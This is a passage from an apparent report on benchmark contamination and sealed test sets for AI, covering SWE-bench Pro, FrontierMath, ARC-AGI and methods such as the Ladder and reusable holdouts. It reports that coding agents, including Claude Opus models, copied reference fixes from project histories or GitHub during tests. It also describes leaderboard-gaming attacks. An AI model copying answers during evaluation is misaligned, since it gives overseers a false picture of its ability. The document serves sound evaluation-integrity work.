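| The templates | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Both | 85% | 80% | 5 |

As with any leak, remembered answers add less to the score of a model that can already solve most of the tasks, so practice shrinks the gap between public and withheld seeds. The model in the last row gained 35 points on the public seeds from exposure to the benchmark, yet its gap is less than half that of the model that only remembers some instances. With 16 instances per set, the test would probably not detect either gap.

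The gap test therefore cannot distinguish a model that has practised the templates from one that was already good at physics. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs tasks from templates the developer has not seen.

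## SWE-bench Pro and partly private coding benchmarks

The data company Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025 as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI publishes fewer than half of its 1,865 tasks, and some of the unpublished tasks use private company code that was never online. Models score lower on the private code than on the public tasks. Contamination may be one reason, but the two sets also come from different projects, and later audits found copied fixes and faulty tests in the public set.

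### Public, held-out and commercial tasks

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divide the benchmark into three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Source of the code | Code public? | Tasks public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Yes | No |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 projects from start-ups | No | No |

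The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License. These let anyone use and change the code, but anyone who distributes a modified version must release its source code under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to deter AI companies from training commercial models on the code. This works only if companies respect the licences and can recognise the code they cover, which may be difficult if a file was copied into another project without its licence notice.

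Scale bought the commercial code from start-ups. This code is better protected because it is not online, so crawlers cannot collect it. However, the provider of a closed model still receives the code that an agent reads during a test. Scale cannot legally release the code, so outsiders cannot check those tasks or their grading.

Deng and colleagues are keeping the held-out set so that they can later test whether models have overfitted to the public tasks. The set is less useful for detecting whether a model has memorised the projects themselves, because the code in both sets is public. According to the benchmark's web page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale will not put held-out results on its public leaderboards.

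For SWE-bench Pro, people rewrote each task description and added a list of requirements, to avoid the unstated requirements that made some SWE-bench Verified tasks unfair. They usually also gave the names of any functions the tests call. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them.

### Scores on public and private code

Scale AI limited each of its first runs to 50 turns and $2. It later ran newer models with looser limits and a simpler agent program, mini-swe-agent. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, has collected the later scores from Scale's private leaderboard. The table includes only models that Scale appears to have run in the same way on both sets:

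| Model | Runs | Public | Commercial | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | First | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | First | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | First | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | First | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | First | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Later | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (xHigh) | Later | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
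| Muse Spark | Later | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Later | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

All nine models did worse on the commercial code. Chance alone could explain the gap for four of them: the two Claude Opus models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

When both runs had the same limits, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 8.5 points lower on the commercial tasks than on the public ones. Morph's comparison shows a gap of almost 34 points, with 9.1% on the commercial tasks and 42.7% on the public ones, because the public score comes from a later run that allowed up to 250 turns with no limit on cost.

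Even a fair comparison of scores on public and private tasks does not isolate contamination. Deng and colleagues found that models solved under 10% of the tasks from some public repositories, while some models solved over 50% of the tasks from others, so a different choice of repositories could easily produce a 10-point gap. Jain's study for Cursor also showed that agents can look up public projects' fixes during a test, but they will not find a start-up's private fix on the web.

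Comparing two models' gaps is more informative, because any difference in difficulty between the sets affects both models. GPT-5.4 lost about 11 points more than Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 may have benefited more from exposure to the public code, or it may be weaker at the kind of software start-ups write. The difference is weak evidence for either explanation, because it is only slightly larger than chance would normally produce and is the largest among the six possible pairs of later models.

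### The fall from Verified to Pro

When Scale released SWE-bench Pro, most leading models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, while the best model scored about 23% on Pro's public set. Contamination is only one of several possible reasons for a model to score lower on Pro than on Verified, though Morph calls the difference between the two scores "the cleanest measure of how much Verified overstates capability".

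Pro's tasks are much larger than Verified's. Its reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Pro covers Go, JavaScript and TypeScript as well as Python, and many models did worse on JavaScript and TypeScript. The limits on Scale's first runs lowered the scores further. When Scale loosened those limits, GPT-5's score on the same public tasks rose from 25.9% to 41.8%.

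*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes the general point that moving to a newer benchmark changes the sample of tasks, so a difference in scores does not isolate memorisation. To see how much memorisation would be needed, suppose that a model's true skill on Verified is only 23%, the same as its Pro score, and that memory accounts for the rest of its 70%. If m is the share of Verified tasks that it remembers, then

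m + (1 − m) × 0.23 = 0.70

This gives m ≈ 0.61, so the model would have to remember working solutions to about 61% of the tasks. That is possible in principle, but disguising Verified's tasks lowered the models' scores by only 6 to 14 points in Chen and colleagues' study. Pro's harder tasks probably explain much of the fall in scores from Verified to Pro.

The drop in score from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro is also a poor way to compare models. In developer-reported scores, Claude Fable 5 fell from 95.0% on Verified to 80.0% on Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.6% to 54.2%. Gemini's larger drop could mean that it had memorised more of Verified, or that it is a weaker model and lost more because Pro's tasks are harder.

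### Evidence that Pro has leaked

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro over SWE-bench Verified, partly because it had searched for memorised material and found that leaks were much rarer and less serious in Pro, where no model had produced a complete verbatim fix. OpenAI gave no counts.

The absence of complete fixes is only weak evidence against memorisation, because reciting a hundred lines spread over four files is much harder than reciting the two lines that GPT-5.2 remembered from Django. Remembering a single name can also help a model, as with `edit_only` on Verified. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screened for memorised solutions on Pro as well as Verified for the Claude Opus 4.7 release.

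*AgentSeal*, an audit posted on a Hugging Face forum, tested the licence barrier by searching for copies of Pro's material. It found text from the gold patch in other repositories for 234 of the 731 public tasks (32%), and the hidden tests' code in the public pull request for 148 (20%). Whatever the original licence requires, copies can spread through forks (copies of a project that others develop separately), course projects and datasets for testing agents.

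The audit does not show that any model trained on these copies. It had no dates for the 234 matches, so some people may have made their copies after the models were trained, or even because of the benchmark. A separate comparison with an index of the kind of data used for training found matching content for only 12 tasks. The audit also reports that 76 "source repositories" probably appear in a large public collection of code, but the public set draws on only 11 repositories, so it is unclear what the 76 counts.

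### Copied fixes and faulty grading

Agents could get the answers more directly, because Pro's original test environments included each project's full history. In March 2026, a user of mini-swe-agent reported on its GitHub page that Claude Opus 4.6 had done so in 21 of 100 Pro tasks. In May, according to Morph, the company Datacurve found that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had cheated on more than 12% of the tasks it reviewed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had dropped Pro because of such copying.

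Datacurve also audited the grading and reported that the tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Morph adds these figures and concludes that Pro misgraded about a third of attempts. That is right only if both percentages are shares of all attempts. If the first is a share of wrong solutions and the second a share of correct ones, the overall error rate is between 8.5% and 24%. Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE, but OpenAI and Scale later found many faults in Pro too.

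OpenAI published its audit in July as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI therefore estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks the filter had passed.

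By then, the best score on the public set had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Others depend on unstated requirements, so a model is more likely to pass them if it remembers or copies the solution, as was the case on Verified.

Scale responded with a repaired version of the public set, which Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The total of 480 affected tasks is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 228 of the repairs mainly concerned the grading set-up or environment. For 119 others, they added a requirement that the tests enforced but the instructions had not stated.

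One of these tasks is to change vuls, a security scanner, so that it can list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test requires an application to be listed as `Sample`, but agents that followed the original instructions wrote `Sample.app`. No system had solved the task, but all five systems tested solved it once the instructions mentioned removing `.app`. To check that repaired instructions were sufficient, Dan and colleagues had a second engineer solve the task without seeing the original version or the reference solution. That engineer's work then had to pass the hidden tests.

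During the repairs, one leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The 114 it no longer solved amount to about 16 percentage points on the full set of 731 tasks. Scale therefore removed the project histories and cut off all network access except to the model itself.

Under these rules, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes were public before the models' training ended, and that blocking the network doesn't prevent recall. The score shows that nearly all the repaired tasks are solvable and that the best models have saturated the public set, but not how many of the solutions came from memory.

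### Newly written tasks

A benchmark can avoid reusing old fixes if people invent its tasks. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote 100 requests for changes to existing software. They could not use any bug that already had a public fix. Each engineer wrote a reference solution and a grader, which gives partial credit for meeting some of the requirements. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* makes 24 of the tasks public and keeps 76 private.

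Vrdoljak and colleagues also compared the tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets of software tasks. They looked for matching project versions and task identifiers, and for text and code with similar meaning. An AI judge then reviewed the closest pairs and found no duplicates, though a minority of the tasks concern the same component as a public task. This makes accidental reuse of a known benchmark task unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a similar fix elsewhere on the web.

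The projects are nearly all public, so an agent may know their code well without having seen the requested change. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on ExpertCrowd-SWE, GPT-6 Astra 63.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 46.5%. These scores cannot be compared directly with those on SWE-bench Pro, because ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit and its creators selected tasks that were difficult for leading models.

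The private tasks could later reveal a leak of the public ones, but only a large leak. The published margins of error imply that Opus 5.5's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of about 24 points. For a comparison of 24 public tasks with 76 private ones, the smallest gap that would be significant at the 5% level is

1.96 × 24 × √(1/24 + 1/76) ≈ 11 points

The companies hosting the models have already received the private requests and code, but not the reference solutions, because the agents could not open the files containing them.

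New tasks can still have poor tests. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of DeepSWE, whose tasks are also original. On 36 of 106 tasks, the grader gave full marks to the reference solution even after the auditors had removed one block of its changes. ExpertCrowd-SWE's creators ran their graders on the reference solution and on unchanged code. For nearly half of the tasks, they also ran the graders on deliberately lazy, dishonest or alternative solutions. These checks catch many faults but cannot cover everything an agent might submit.

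Of the 80 coding tasks in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), 34 come from real changes to open-source software, and the other 46 are reimplementations of existing programs or wholly synthetic projects. The benchmark's developers phrase each task as a short, casual request from a colleague, such as a product manager, so that searching for its wording won't lead to the original discussion. They publish everything, including the tests and solutions, so that anyone can check the benchmark.

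Rewording tasks does little to stop models from using memorised fixes, as Chen and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified. WorkBuddy's requests also deliberately omit details, which can favour an agent that remembers the original change. Tencent's developers acknowledge that models may have seen the original code and that published tasks may enter later training data. They plan to release new versions of the benchmark in response.

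### Tasks dated after a model's training

SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench keep the original SWE-bench method but continually collect new issues, so an evaluator can test a model using only issues that were fixed after its training data ended. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) explains that the creators of both benchmarks use AI agents to help collect the issues and set up the software, which people did largely by hand for SWE-bench.

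Recently created repositories can still contain old code. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested three models on 580 repositories created in late 2023, around or after the end of the models' training data. Depending on the model, 68 to 82 repositories showed statistically significant signs of memorisation. About 29 would be expected to do so by chance at the 5% significance level used. Programmers often copy older code or documentation into new projects, which could explain most of the rest.

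The fixes are also online by the time of the test, so evaluators need the same network restrictions as for SWE-bench Pro. ExpertCrowd-SWE's private tasks avoid this problem as long as nobody publishes a similar change.

### Cost and ageing

Newly written tasks require the most expert work. Thirty-nine engineers contributed to ExpertCrowd-SWE, but only 17 of them wrote tasks that reached the final set. Repairing existing tasks takes less work, but the engineers who reviewed Pro's 200 flagged tasks for V2 still spent 404 hours on them, or about two hours per task. Automatic collection takes less effort per task, but it inherits tests that programmers wrote to check one particular fix. Pro's tests had this weakness even after people had reviewed them.

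Once a developer trains a model on data from after a refreshed task's fix, the model may have seen the solution. The evaluator then needs newer tasks and has to rerun older models on them to keep the comparison fair. Small batches of tasks also give imprecise scores. With 50 tasks, chance typically moves a score near 50% by about 7 percentage points.

WorkBuddy's tasks start to become less useful as tests once they are published, because their solutions are public too. ExpertCrowd-SWE's 24 released tasks also become less useful after publication. Its 76 private tasks should stay useful longer, but some address problems that the projects' maintainers have not yet solved. If the maintainers publish a fix, future models may learn it even if the benchmark has not leaked. Vrdoljak and colleagues therefore monitor the projects for such changes.

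Keeping tasks private does not prevent saturation. In early October 2026, four leading models scored about 72% on DeepSWE, within 0.9 points of one another. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to keep writing new tasks and to retire public ones periodically, so their benchmark will have recurring costs too.

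## FrontierMath, ARC-AGI and the case for sealed question sets

An evaluator who uses a template can hide only the values that fill its blanks, so developers can still practise the procedure, as several have done with AndroidWorld's templates. Sealing the question set also hides what kind of task the agent will face. Developers cannot write practice versions of questions they have never seen, so they can raise the score only by making the model better at the subject as a whole. Sealing also prevents most ordinary leaks, both into training data and during the test.

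This argument depends on developers being unable to see the questions, and on the questions differing from anything already published. Both conditions are hard to meet. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and could see most of its problems. The maintainers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, believe that its public puzzles were similar enough to the hidden ones that developers could train for both.

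### Private questions and a public design

People who cannot see a test have to trust whoever keeps it. To reduce the trust required, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* to keep a benchmark's content private and publish its design. The content consists of the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key and the formula for calculating the score. The design consists of a description of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure and evidence that it does so.

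Truong and colleagues use the SAT, an American college entrance exam, as one model for AI benchmarks. The College Board, which runs the exam, keeps current questions secret but publishes the exam's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades, so outsiders can criticise the exam without seeing the next paper. Truong and colleagues think AI benchmarks need stricter secrecy. A student forgets most of an exam, whereas the provider of a hosted model receives every question in full each time someone runs the test.

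The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoids that problem in its tests of face recognition. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images it keeps secret, often even after the test ends. It publishes detailed results, including analyses of demographic bias. Leading AI companies rarely hand over their models in this way.

Publishing a benchmark's design can make sealing its questions less effective. Tutors use the SAT's specifications to write practice papers, and an AI developer could use a benchmark's published design to generate training tasks similar to the sealed ones. A vaguer description would help developers less, but it would also leave outsiders with less to check.

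Truong and colleagues use economic models of how people respond to a test to argue for keeping its content private. Braverman and Garg showed in 2020 that an evaluation needs some randomness to best balance accuracy against the effort people put into gaming it. A benchmark could add this randomness by drawing its questions from a hidden pool, so the same model might get different scores on different draws.

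In a 2018 model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, an employer announces two possible ways of weighting a worker's tasks but not which one it will use. An AI developer unsure whether a benchmark will mainly reward coding or mathematics would likewise have a reason to work on both. This secrecy can beat the best open scheme if the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does.

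Other models give less support to secrecy. Ghalme and colleagues found that an evaluator who hides the rule can get less accurate results if they don't know what participants believe the rule is. Bechavod and colleagues studied participants who pool what they learn from their results, as AI developers might to work out what a fixed hidden test contains. Openness can also be better if people respond to a known test by improving the skill it measures. None of these models is about AI benchmarks, so they are better evidence that secrecy can help than of how much it helps in practice.

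Secrecy also makes conflicts of interest harder to detect. Scale AI ranks models on private tests and also supplies training data to AI companies. Truong and colleagues warn that this data may follow the same patterns as the test tasks, which would give Scale's clients an advantage even if they never saw a test question.

### Who could see FrontierMath's problems

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. The problems range from hard undergraduate exercises to research questions that can take a specialist several days. A model can run Python programs as it works and must submit a definite answer, often a whole number, that a program can check. Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024 and kept nearly all the problems unpublished. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, compared with a previous best of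 2.0%, as The Decoder reported.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which Epoch AI first acknowledged in a footnote to a revised version of its paper, around the time of the o3 announcement. In January 2025, a forum post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the funding, and Epoch AI explained the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

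The contract also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly naming it as the sponsor. Epoch AI asked before the November release and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling the more than 60 contributing mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, but Epoch AI admitted that many of them had not known. According to the forum post, most had expected that only Epoch AI would use their problems. OpenAI's critics seized on the affair, as Meyer (2025) reported for Fortune in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

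In a reply to the post, Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch AI also said it should have insisted on being open with contributors, and later promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part.

OpenAI measured the o3 score itself and announced it before the holdout set was ready. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it without testing o3 on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI later wrote in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page on its methods, that its own results differed from OpenAI's, and suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems.

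None of these accounts contains evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a developer can benefit from access without doing so. It can test several versions of a model on the problems and release the best, or discover that the model is weak in number theory and collect more training material on that subject. Withholding only the solutions also gives weak protection, because developers can still see what to prepare for and could hire mathematicians to solve the problems.

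### What the held-out problems showed

Epoch AI withheld more in Tier 4, the hardest level, which it added in July 2025. OpenAI received 28 of the 48 unpublished problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI kept the other 20 entirely to itself. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the parts that OpenAI could and could not see:

| Level | What OpenAI had received | Problems | Score |
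|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | Problems and solutions | 237 | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3 | Problems only | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4 | Problems and solutions | 28 | 25% |
| Tier 4 | Neither | 20 | 55% |

If access to the solutions had helped, GPT-5.4 Pro should have done better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. In Tiers 1–3, it scored 10 points higher on those problems, but with only 53 problems held out, a gap would have to exceed about 15 points to be significant at the 5% level. In Tier 4, it scored 30 points higher on the problems that OpenAI had not received, solving about 11 of those 20 and 7 of the other 28. Even that gap could be due to chance, because an exact test gives a probability of about 7% for a difference at least as large. Epoch AI also reported that neither gap was significant.

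An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed no sign of benefiting from access either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight Tier 4 problems GPT-5 Pro solved in two runs were among the 20 held out. These results make a large benefit unlikely in Tier 4, but a benefit of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed. The 20 problems were also imperfectly sealed. GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro run on OpenAI's computers, so testing them meant sending OpenAI the problems, though not the solutions.

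Secrecy made mistakes harder to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June, which its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes. Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total.

Epoch AI began its audit after OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's access to the problems, which had caused the controversy, thus also helped to improve the benchmark. Many of the errors probably went unnoticed for more than a year because so few people could read the problems.

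Scores still rose quickly. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that the models of the time would solve under 70% of the problems however often they tried. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on the corrected version and solved the last problem that no model had solved. The problem's author, Jay Pantone, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's method was close to the intended one. Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated.

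OpenAI's access is unlikely to explain this result. A score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems in the corrected Tier 4. If Astra was tested on all 41, it missed at most one of the problems Epoch AI had held back. Anthropic did not have OpenAI's access, yet its Claude Fable 5 had already scored about 90%.

Epoch AI has since tried a test with no known answers to leak. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 public questions, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that nobody had answered by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two within the standard budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none.

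As solutions appear and enter training data, Epoch AI can compare later models only on the problems that were still unsolved when those models' training data ended. This shrinks the test and probably removes the easier problems first. The method also requires a reliable way to check answers to unsolved problems, which few subjects other than mathematics have.

### ARC-AGI and questions sent to hosted models

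François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019. Its puzzles consist of coloured grids that change according to an unstated rule. The solver sees a few grids before and after the change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the benchmark, divides the tasks into three sets:

| Set | Who can see the tasks | Main use |
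|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research and practice |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize and the providers whose models it tests | Ranking commercial models |
| Private | A small number of trusted parties | Final scores in ARC Prize's competition |

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The middle set is semi-private because ARC Prize has to send its tasks to the companies that host the models. ARC Prize requires these companies to agree not to retain the data, but acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time. It also switches off web search, since a search query could expose part of a task online. Outsiders cannot check whether a company keeps its promise, so Google later tried a technical form of protection in a pilot with Gemini.

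For the private set, ARC Prize uses much the same arrangement as NIST. Entrants submit programs that run without internet access, so they cannot send the tasks anywhere. But this excludes hosted models such as GPT and Claude, as ARC Prize notes in its competition rules. ARC Prize therefore cannot use its best-protected tasks to compare the leading commercial models.

ARC Prize looks for leaks in its semi-private set by comparing scores on it with scores on the public set. If the gap narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. In PARAMETR-Bench, by contrast, a wide gap would suggest that the public tasks had leaked.

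Differences in difficulty complicate ARC Prize's check. In 2024, *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported that the winning program from the 2020 competition scored 39% on the public tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones, while a newer system by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% and 43%. ARC Prize now says that the public tasks in this first version were easier, so overfitting may account for only part of the older program's gap. A gap can also close without any leak if a model can solve nearly every task in both sets.

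Like Epoch AI, ARC Prize accepts money from AI companies, but it has stricter rules about what they get in return. It publishes the names of all its donors and gives none of them privileged access to the hidden tasks. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company, such as shares or a job offer, take no part in decisions about testing that company's models. Three outside academics review the policy. Such rules could have prevented much of the dispute over FrontierMath, although outsiders still have to trust ARC Prize to follow them.

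### Practising for hidden puzzles

A developer can train a model for hidden tasks if the public ones are similar enough. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a simple method. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, then uses a program to check the solutions. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct solutions and repeats the process, if necessary for millions of puzzles. The foundation believes that leading models have had this sort of training for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their developers intended it.

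Part of its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave the model the grids as numbers, without naming the benchmark or explaining that each number stood for a colour. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. It had almost certainly seen ARC-AGI material in training, but the colour code is public, so this is not evidence that it had seen any hidden puzzles. The test also doesn't show how much the training raised the model's score.

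The 2025 competition is better evidence that practice can help with unseen puzzles. A team from Nvidia won with 24%, using a model of only four billion parameters. The team trained it on artificial puzzles, then trained it further during the test on the examples in each task. The competition's final scores come from the private set, whose puzzles the team could not see. The result does not separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

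If the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones, a sealed set gives little more protection than a fresh seed. The foundation concludes that the hidden tasks should differ in kind from any published example. But the more they differ, the less outsiders can learn about the test from the published examples.

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, applies this idea to agents. It consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, without being told either. Each game has at least six levels, and the score depends on how few actions the agent needs compared with people playing for the first time.

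To keep the games distinct, the designers considered how long a program must be to solve them. If two games each needed a 100-line program, and a single 100-line program could solve both, the designers would regard the games as too similar. They also avoided resemblances to existing video games and kept the games' informal names secret, since a name might give away the goal.

Hosting exposes these games too, because the provider receives every screen the agent sees. The games respond to the same actions in the same way, so a provider that recorded successful runs could train its next model on them without seeing the games' code.

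In March 2026, leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, while people could solve every game. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the semi-private set with ARC Prize's standard software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% on the same set with software that used OpenAI's method of preserving the model's reasoning between moves. With that software and at its highest effort setting, the model needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

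ARC Prize considers this meaningful progress in handling unfamiliar problems and reports no sign of a leak. The scores do not reveal whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar games of its own, as developers may have done with the earlier puzzles. The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% also shows that software can change a score on hidden tasks by far more than most leaks do.

### How reported scores wear out a sealed set

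A sealed set can lose its value even if nobody ever sees the questions, because every reported score reveals something about them. Imagine that 50 equally able models, each with a true skill of 50%, take a test of 100 tasks. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points

The highest of 50 independent, normally distributed scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The best model is therefore expected to score 50 + 2.25 × 5, or about 61%, but it would fall back to about 50% on new tasks. This gap is smaller if the models tend to succeed on the same tasks or if the test is larger. With 10,000 tasks, the expected gap would be only about 1 point.

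One developer can get the same advantage by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. On the 100-task test, the best of 27 equally able versions would score about 10 points too high.

A developer who uses each score to plan the next attempt can do much better. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt describe an attack on tests with yes-or-no answers. Suppose a developer submits 200 sheets of random answers to 100 such questions. Roughly half the sheets will score above 50%, with an average of about 54%. If the developer keeps these and takes the majority answer to each question, the combined sheet should score nearly 80%, even though no knowledge of the subject went into it. The attack requires random answers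 to be right often, so it would not work on most agent benchmarks. A random program, for example, almost never repairs a bug. But developers could still use repeated scores to choose between real versions of an agent.

The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, limits how much such feedback reveals. The developer has a public set of the same kind as the hidden one. Whenever the developer asks for a score, a program compares the scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns only the public score, which the developer could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. Each noisy score uses up part of a fixed budget, and once the budget is gone, the keeper needs a new hidden set.

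Dwork and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with random labels, where no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Ordinary reuse of a holdout set made a classifier appear over 60% accurate, while their method kept the estimate near 50%.

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, is simpler. The leaderboard changes a developer's score only if a new submission beats that developer's previous best by a set margin. Suppose the leaderboard shows 50% on the 100-task test and the margin is 15 points. Fifty more versions with a true skill of 50% would together have less than a one-in-ten chance of changing the score. However, a version with a true skill of 60% would also have less than a one-in-five chance of changing it, so the rule hides real progress as well as lucky gains.

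Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best reported score grows very slowly with the number of submissions. For k submissions and n questions, the bound is, up to a constant,

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

With 50 submissions and 100,000 questions, the Ladder's error bound is about 0.05, or 5 points. With only 100 questions it rises to about 0.44, or 44 points, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Most agent benchmarks have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, so the bound guarantees little for them, although the Ladder may work better in practice. The reusable holdout also needs a large hidden set for its guarantee to be useful.

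Both methods also work only if developers learn about the hidden questions solely through the scores. They offer no protection if a provider stores the questions an evaluator sends to its model. They also could not have limited OpenAI's use of the FrontierMath problems it owned, because the company could score its own models on them as often as it liked.

ARC Prize mostly relies on simpler measures. During its 2025 competition, it showed entrants their scores on the semi-private set, then used the private set to decide the winners. It tells AI companies not to use its tests to develop models. It also plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year, so that important comparisons move to less exposed tasks. *Position* (2025), which favours using competitions to evaluate AI, similarly argues that reliable evaluation needs a steady supply of new tasks. Yearly replacement may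 still be too slow, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% in about six months.

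## The Gemini pilot in which the developer could not see the questions

In August 2026, Google let outside evaluators test one of its Gemini models on private prompts in a set-up meant to hide the prompts from Google and the model from the evaluators. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the pilot on Google DeepMind's website in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The pilot used technical checks to replace some of the trust that ARC Prize has to place in AI companies. But Google supplied the hardware and some software that nobody outside the company could inspect, so the evaluators still depended on its honesty.

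### Questions or weights

To avoid sending questions to the developer's servers, an evaluator would need the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers could run a copy of the model. The weights are so valuable that developers rarely hand them over. In *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the pilot, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

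Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the conflict using sets. Let P_D be the information that the developer wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the developer. P_E and R_D are the same with the roles reversed. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem if both of these overlaps contain something:

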